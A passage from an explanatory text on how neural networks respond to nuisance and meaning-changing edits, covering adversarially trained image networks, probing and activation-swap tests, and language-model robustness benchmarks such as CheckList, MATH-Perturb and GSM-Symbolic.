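When a search changed a source image until its activations in a standard network nearly matched those of a target image, the result often still looked like the source. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembled the target, even when the search started from random noise or the target belonged to a class absent from the training data. The search used no image prior, so the resemblance must come from the network.

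The search was also limited in how far it could move from the source image. A small change was enough to bring the standard network's activations close to the target's. The adversarially trained network required a change much larger than 3, the Euclidean limit used in its training. Even when the search limit was too small for a good match, some visible features of the target appeared.

This network correctly classified 92.39% of unaltered test images and 81.91% under attacks of length 3. The standard network scored 98.01% and 4.74%.

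These findings need not conflict with those of Tramèr and colleagues, whose adversarially trained digit classifiers often kept their answer when the digit changed, because matching a network's features is a much stricter condition than matching its answer. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations just before its logits, so with nine classes there are at least 2,039 independent directions in which those activations can change without changing the logits.

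Suppose a network's features are t and n, and it outputs the sign of n although the correct answer is the sign of t. Matching the features recovers the whole input, so the features pass Engstrom and colleagues' test, but the network's output does not depend on t.

This may not explain the digit classifiers' errors, since those experiments used different images and a different norm. To test whether it does, one could train a linear probe on the digit classifier's last features and apply it to the altered digits that the classifier got wrong. If the probe gave the same labels as people, the features would still contain the change and the final layer would be at fault. If it didn't, the information might be lost or just hard to extract, and the next step would be to try a more flexible probe.

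### Tests for each claim

Probing the network, changing its input and intervening on its activations each test something different, so most of the four claims need more than one of these tests.

| Claim | Tests that would support it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A probe of any kind predicts the factor on new inputs, including pairs in which only the factor changes | A powerful probe may do most of the work, and a failed probe doesn't prove absence |
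| Easy to read out | A linear probe passes the same test and does better than one trained on the raw input or on an untrained network's activations | The output may not use what the probe finds |
| In use | Changing only the factor in the input changes the output, and moving the activations as the factor does has the same effect | The result may hold only for the inputs tested |
| Organised as the oracle would organise it | Distances between activations agree with the oracle's answers for many nuisance and task-relevant changes, including changes found by searching for exceptions | A network with the same outputs may be organised differently |

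The probe tests need pairs of inputs in which only the factor changes, because a probe for leg count could otherwise succeed by identifying the species. To test the claim about use, the intervention should change only the part of the activations that supposedly represents the factor. Replacing the whole layer with activations from an altered input would prove nothing, because the later layers would just compute the altered input's output. An intervention can also create activations that no real input produces, and the network's response to those may not reflect how it normally works. The claim about organisation also requires evidence that the output depends on the distances, since an unused part of the layer could account for them.

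In Vo and colleagues' tests with five-legged animals, a linear probe found the leg count, but the models' answers seldom reflected it. To help explain why, researchers could take the difference in activations between pictures with four and five legs and add increasing multiples of it to the activations for a four-legged animal. If the answer eventually changed to five, the model can use the leg count to some extent, and what it has learned about the species probably outweighs the count in ordinary pictures. If the answer never changed, the later layers might not use the count at all.

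## Nuisance edits and meaning-changing edits in language models

An image's pixel values can be changed slightly in any direction, but text is made of discrete tokens, and no word lies a tenth of the way from "Canada" to "France". A language model converts each token into an embedding, and directions exist only in these embeddings and in later activations. A small step from a token's embedding usually ends at a point that matches no token, so no typed text could produce it. Researchers therefore edit the text instead of taking small steps.

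Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, use short puzzles. In one, Maya lives in Brookfield, Brookfield is in Canada, and the model has to name the country where Maya lives. This puzzle allows several kinds of edit.

| Edit | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "lives" becomes "resides" | Canada |
| Renamed person | "Maya" becomes "Priya" | Canada |
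| Irrelevant sentence | Add "Maya's brother once visited France" | Canada |
| Changed condition | Brookfield is in France | France |
| Negation | Brookfield is not in Canada | Unknown |

The first three are nuisance edits and the last two are task-relevant. The irrelevant sentence adds five words and the negation adds only one, so counting changed words matches the oracle no better than a pixel norm does.

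### Paired tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software with large numbers of edits. An invariance test might take a tweet thanking an airline for a different flight to Chicago and change the city to Dallas, which should not affect the sentiment. One commercial sentiment classifier failed about 21% of these tests. A directional test specifies which way the output may move. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, but the same classifier failed about 35% of these tests. A model that ignored the insult would pass, so this kind of test is better at detecting changes in the wrong direction than failures to respond.

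Contrast sets test whether a model changes its answer when an edit changes the correct one. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020), researchers edited test examples from ten datasets by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. In one dataset, a model must classify a sentence about two photographs as true or false. If the sentence correctly says that two similar dogs face each other, changing "two" to "three" makes it false. Models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25%.

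In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used similar edits for training. They paid people to change film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment, for example by replacing "worst" with "wildest" and 3 stars with 8. A recurrent network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other unedited reviews but 55.7% on edited ones. Training on both versions closed the gap, because words the editors didn't change then appeared equally often under both labels and no longer predicted either one.

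Reading-comprehension models can also react too little to edits that change a question's meaning. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini and colleagues replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in a question about the fort's new name following a Spanish attack. The model still answered "San Mateo", with slightly more confidence than before. Training on such altered questions made this error less common.

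Training a language model to ignore harmless edits can make it worse at noticing edits that change the meaning, a trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues also found with digits. In *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), Chen, Ji and Evans report that adversarial training with synonyms can make a model more likely to miss a negation or an antonym. They added a loss that pulls a sentence's activations towards those of its harmless edits and pushes them away from those of its meaning-changing edits. This made models more robust to both kinds of edit.

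### Edits that invalidate a method

Newer language models solve problems in many steps, and a small edit can make the usual steps wrong. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways, changing as little text as possible. A simple edit, usually new numbers, keeps the original solution method valid, while a hard edit makes it invalid. Both change the final answer, so both are task-relevant if the oracle judges answers. If it judges methods, the simple edit is a nuisance.

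| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals, by 5 to 32 percentage points. (The drops in the paper's abstract, 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, are relative to the simple edits.) Much of this drop may have occurred because the edited problems were simply harder. The editors often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error, and a model could fail such a problem without trying the method that solved the original.

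The errors are better evidence. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The person seated in the middle therefore has to present second, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36.

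Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted that the three must sit together, but treated this as the only condition and answered 1/12. It was wrong in 10 of 20 trials, and 3 of those 10 errors were of this kind. In another pair, the original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the edited version asks for the smallest. o1-mini gave both 10 and 13, as if answering the original question, although that question was not in its prompt. It did this in 5 of 20 trials and answered correctly in the other 15.

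Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of these two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or conditions. With only 20 cases, o1-mini's true share could be from about 22% to 61%. The errors attributed to memorisation resemble shortcut learning, with a familiar method as the shortcut.

Giving models the original problem and its solution as an example helped nearly all of them with the simple edits. On the hard edits, the large commercial models solved 24% to 40% of the problems they had previously failed, but also failed many they had previously solved. For most models the net gain was under 5 points. This would often happen in a system that looks up similar solved problems, because text embeddings place a hard edit almost as close to its original as a simple one.

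### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic

Arithmetic word problems test nuisance edits more cleanly because each has a single numerical answer. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) traces this work to 2023, when researchers found that adding irrelevant sentences to grade-school problems substantially reduced models' accuracy.

The best-known nuisance edits to math word problems come from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which adds clauses that don't affect the answer. In its standard example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The edited problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the tested models' accuracy by up to 65%.

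*GSM-Symbolic* also changed names and numbers, which lowered accuracy far less than inserting clauses did. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, attributes drops of over 60% to "clause insertion or value substitution", but only the inserted clauses had effects that large.

More recent results show a smaller effect. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand *GSM-Symbolic* problems, each paired with its original. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified problems, and in 1.8% of pairs it solved the original but not the modified version. Letting it write and run code did not make it more robust. The test changed details such as names and numbers, so it does not show how the model handles misleading clauses.

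In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions about logical arguments. When they rewrote questions that the model had answered correctly, adding irrelevant sentences led to a wrong answer in 10 of 219 cases (4.6%), and changing the wording did so in 11 of 215 (5.1%). On a broader set of exam questions, six kinds of rewrite turned 8.1% of correct answers into wrong ones for Qwen and 7.2% for a second model, Gemma 4 31B. Qwen had to choose a letter without reasoning first, so it might do better in normal use.

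Nuisance edits therefore still change some answers, but far fewer than the worst results of 2024 suggest. The evidence on hard edits is older, since *MATH-Perturb* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and its scores are weak evidence of how often current models use a method that no longer works after the edit.

### Contamination as a rival explanation

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score may drop after an edit only because recall had inflated the original score. Contamination can hide excessive sensitivity to edits that preserve the answer, because a recalled answer is still right. When an edit changes the answer, the recalled answer is wrong and the model appears excessively invariant.

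MATH has a training set, which developers openly train on, and a test set, which they are supposed to keep out of training. Huang and colleagues edited problems from both.

| Model | Source of the problems | Original | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | Training set | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| MetaMath-13B | Test set | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Training set | 45.1% | 35.4% | 11.0% |
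| Llama-3.1-8B | Test set | 24.3% | 26.1% | 8.7% |
| o1-mini | Training set | 93.9% | 93.3% | 79.3% |
| o1-mini | Test set | 94.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% |

MetaMath's score on the training problems came mostly from recall, since changing the numbers lowered it to the level of the test problems. The same pattern is weaker in Llama and almost absent in o1-mini. But o1-mini lost 15 to 17 points on the hard edits, whether the problems came from the training set or the test set.

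The test problems are also public and could have leaked into the training data. But if o1-mini had only memorised their answers, the simple edits should have hurt it too. The results fit better with a memorised method, which would still work after a simple edit but fail after a hard one. They would also fit if the hard edits just made the problems more difficult. Only one model, Gemma-2-9B, repeated its response to the original problem word for word, and it did so in only one problem pair.

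### Certifying an edit

All these tests assume that someone has correctly judged whether an edit changes the right answer, which is difficult even for short sentences. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of changing "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" to "I saw the man with a telescope", which may or may not mean the same thing. The kiwi clause is also hard to judge. The right answer is 190 because small kiwis are still kiwis, but people seldom mention a detail for no reason, so a reader might take the clause as a hint to leave the small ones out.

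Hu and colleagues took their exam-question rewrites from a published benchmark and later had an AI system audit 600 of them. The system accepted every rewrite in two of the six families and 61 of 100 in a third, but rejected all 300 in the other three. If those 300 changed the questions, many of the apparent failures might have been correct responses. But among audited rewrites of questions Qwen had originally answered correctly, Qwen failed on 7.4% of the rejected ones and 8.6% of the accepted ones. The audit may have been too strict. It also filled in some verdicts by default, and Hu and colleagues treat its labels as preliminary.

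AI judges have more trouble with harder material. *FaithformBench* (2026) alters correct mathematical solutions to make them wrong, then uses GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus to judge whether each alteration worked. All three found more failed alterations in difficult datasets than in grade-school problems. They agreed closely overall, but mainly about the alterations that had worked. A judge can also have the same weakness that an edit is meant to test. For example, a model that reads "not every student" as "no student" would judge a change from one to the other to be harmless.

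Human checkers are more reliable but slow. For *MATH-Perturb*, a second annotator checked each answer, and the researchers then reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the official answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven families of edits at five levels of severity to 100 grade-school problems and keeps only the edits that pass a validity check.

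Some designs avoid much of the problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambles how a problem is presented and tells the model how to unscramble it, so the content stays the same by construction. But a model may fail at the unscrambling instead of the mathematics. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) leaves the question unchanged and edits the first steps of a solution that the model has to complete. A false step such as 3 + 4 = 8 is a nuisance edit because it doesn't change the question's correct answer.

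*ReverseMath* (2026) creates a new problem with a known answer by swapping the original answer with one of the given numbers. Suppose Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the original problem is to find the total, which is 12. The reversed problem is to find how many boxes she bought if she has 12 pens in boxes of 4, so the answer must be 3. A second model checks that the new problem has exactly one solution and that the wording doesn't reveal it. The new wording is also less likely to have been in the training data.

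### Swapping parts of the activations

Paired edits can also help locate meaning inside a model. Paraphrases can produce similar activations, but almost never identical ones. Dasgupta and colleagues looked for directions along which activations differ little between paraphrases but a lot when the meaning changes.

They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around an original such as "What is the official language of France?". Every group has 20 paraphrases and 20 changes of meaning, half of them slight (asking for the currency instead) and half a complete change of topic. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token in nine models with 4 to 16 billion weights, then subtracted the original's activations from those of each edited version. For a direction v, they calculated

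λ = (average squared movement along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared movement along v under paraphrase),

with a small constant added to the denominator for stability. If the two averages are 5 and 4 along one direction and 2 and 0.1 along another, the ratios are 1.25 and 20. The second direction moves less when the meaning changes, but it is much more selective.

The 32 directions with the highest ratios form a subspace called the invariant subspace, because paraphrases hardly move activations within it. Everything at right angles to it is the nuisance subspace, which has over 4,000 dimensions in most of the models. Half of each group's edits were used to find the directions, and the other half to test them.

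In the test, they replaced one part of the original's activations with the same part from another prompt, the donor, and let the model continue. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after, which is 0 if nothing changes. These are the averages for Llama-3-8B:

| Part replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has a changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
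| Invariant | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Nuisance | 0.138 | 0.114 |

The other eight models showed the same pattern. When the invariant part came from an unrelated group, Llama's figure rose to 0.986. These swaps are evidence that the model uses the contents of the invariant subspace, and being used by the model is one of the four senses of "encodes".

The swap results are weaker evidence that the subspace is special. Paraphrases differ least along its directions, so swapping in a paraphrase's values changes the activations very little and should have little effect. A fairer test would compare swaps that change the activations by the same amount. The subspace is also smaller than it appears, because the researchers used only ten changes of meaning from each group to find it, so at most ten directions can have a ratio above zero. Results hardly differed when they kept 1, 10 or 32 directions.

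The nuisance subspace probably still contains some meaning, as Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge. When the nuisance part was replaced with that of a paraphrase, Llama's output changed over three times as much as when the invariant part was replaced. Dasgupta and colleagues also note that each group has its own subspace, so they have not found a general set of directions for meaning. They acknowledge that they used synthetic sentences and did not systematically test other languages or long texts.

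### Following a rewrite through the layers

Hu and colleagues controlled for the size of the change. For each question a model answered correctly, they compared the model's activations at the last token of the prompt with its activations for a rewritten version. They predicted which rewrites would cause errors using a score based on three numbers: the correct answer's lead on the original question, the distance between the two sets of activations at one layer, and how much that distance grew over the next two layers. On the exam questions, the score ranked a rewrite that caused an error above a harmless one 95% of the time for Qwen, compared with 87% for the lead alone. When they applied the same score to the logic questions, it did worse than the lead alone (93% against 96%).

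The distance between two activations doesn't measure the direction in which they differ. Suppose the activations differ by (1, 0) at the first layer and by either (1, 1) or (1, −1) two layers later. In both cases the difference has grown from length 1 to √2, but if the correct answer's lead depends on the second coordinate, one difference can increase that lead while the other reduces it.

To test this, the researchers took 44 questions for which one rewrite had failed and another had succeeded. They replaced the sideways direction of the failed rewrite's activations with that of the successful one, keeping the lengths the same. This corrected 33 of the 44 answers (75%), while random directions corrected about 39%. The reverse swap made 34% of the correct answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions.

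A later experiment in Qwen targeted the attention output of a late layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The researchers subtracted the output for the rewritten question from the output for the original. They then added this difference, the paired corrective direction, while the model processed the rewritten question.

A correction might work only by pushing the model towards a letter, such as B. To control for this, the researchers took directions from other questions with the same correct letter. They matched all the directions in length, and also matched the length of the component's output after the change. They presented each question with its options in four orders, which gave 37 failures to repair. For each failure, they tested one paired correction and four of each control.

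| Direction added | Answers repaired |
|---|---|
| Paired, from the same question | 16 of 37 |
| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 |
| From another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

The paired direction therefore carries information about the particular question that neither its length nor the correct letter explains. But this doesn't show that the rewrite caused the error through this component, and 21 of the 37 answers stayed wrong. The correction also can't repair a model in use, because computing it requires the original question.

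Hu and colleagues describe several other limits. The 37 failures come from only 23 questions. AI systems, not people, checked that the rewrites preserved meaning, and the same model both wrote and reviewed them. An earlier test on all rewrites, not just failed ones, found no clear benefit from the correction, partly because some rewrites make a question easier for the model and the correction removes that help. The researchers decided to focus on failures after seeing this result, although they settled on the new rule before testing it on new questions.

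Whether a rewrite causes an error can also depend on the order of the options. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one of the four orders, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. Option order is itself a nuisance, so most of these errors came from a combination of two changes that should not have mattered. Testing only one order would have missed many of these errors and made the rest appear to come from the wording alone.
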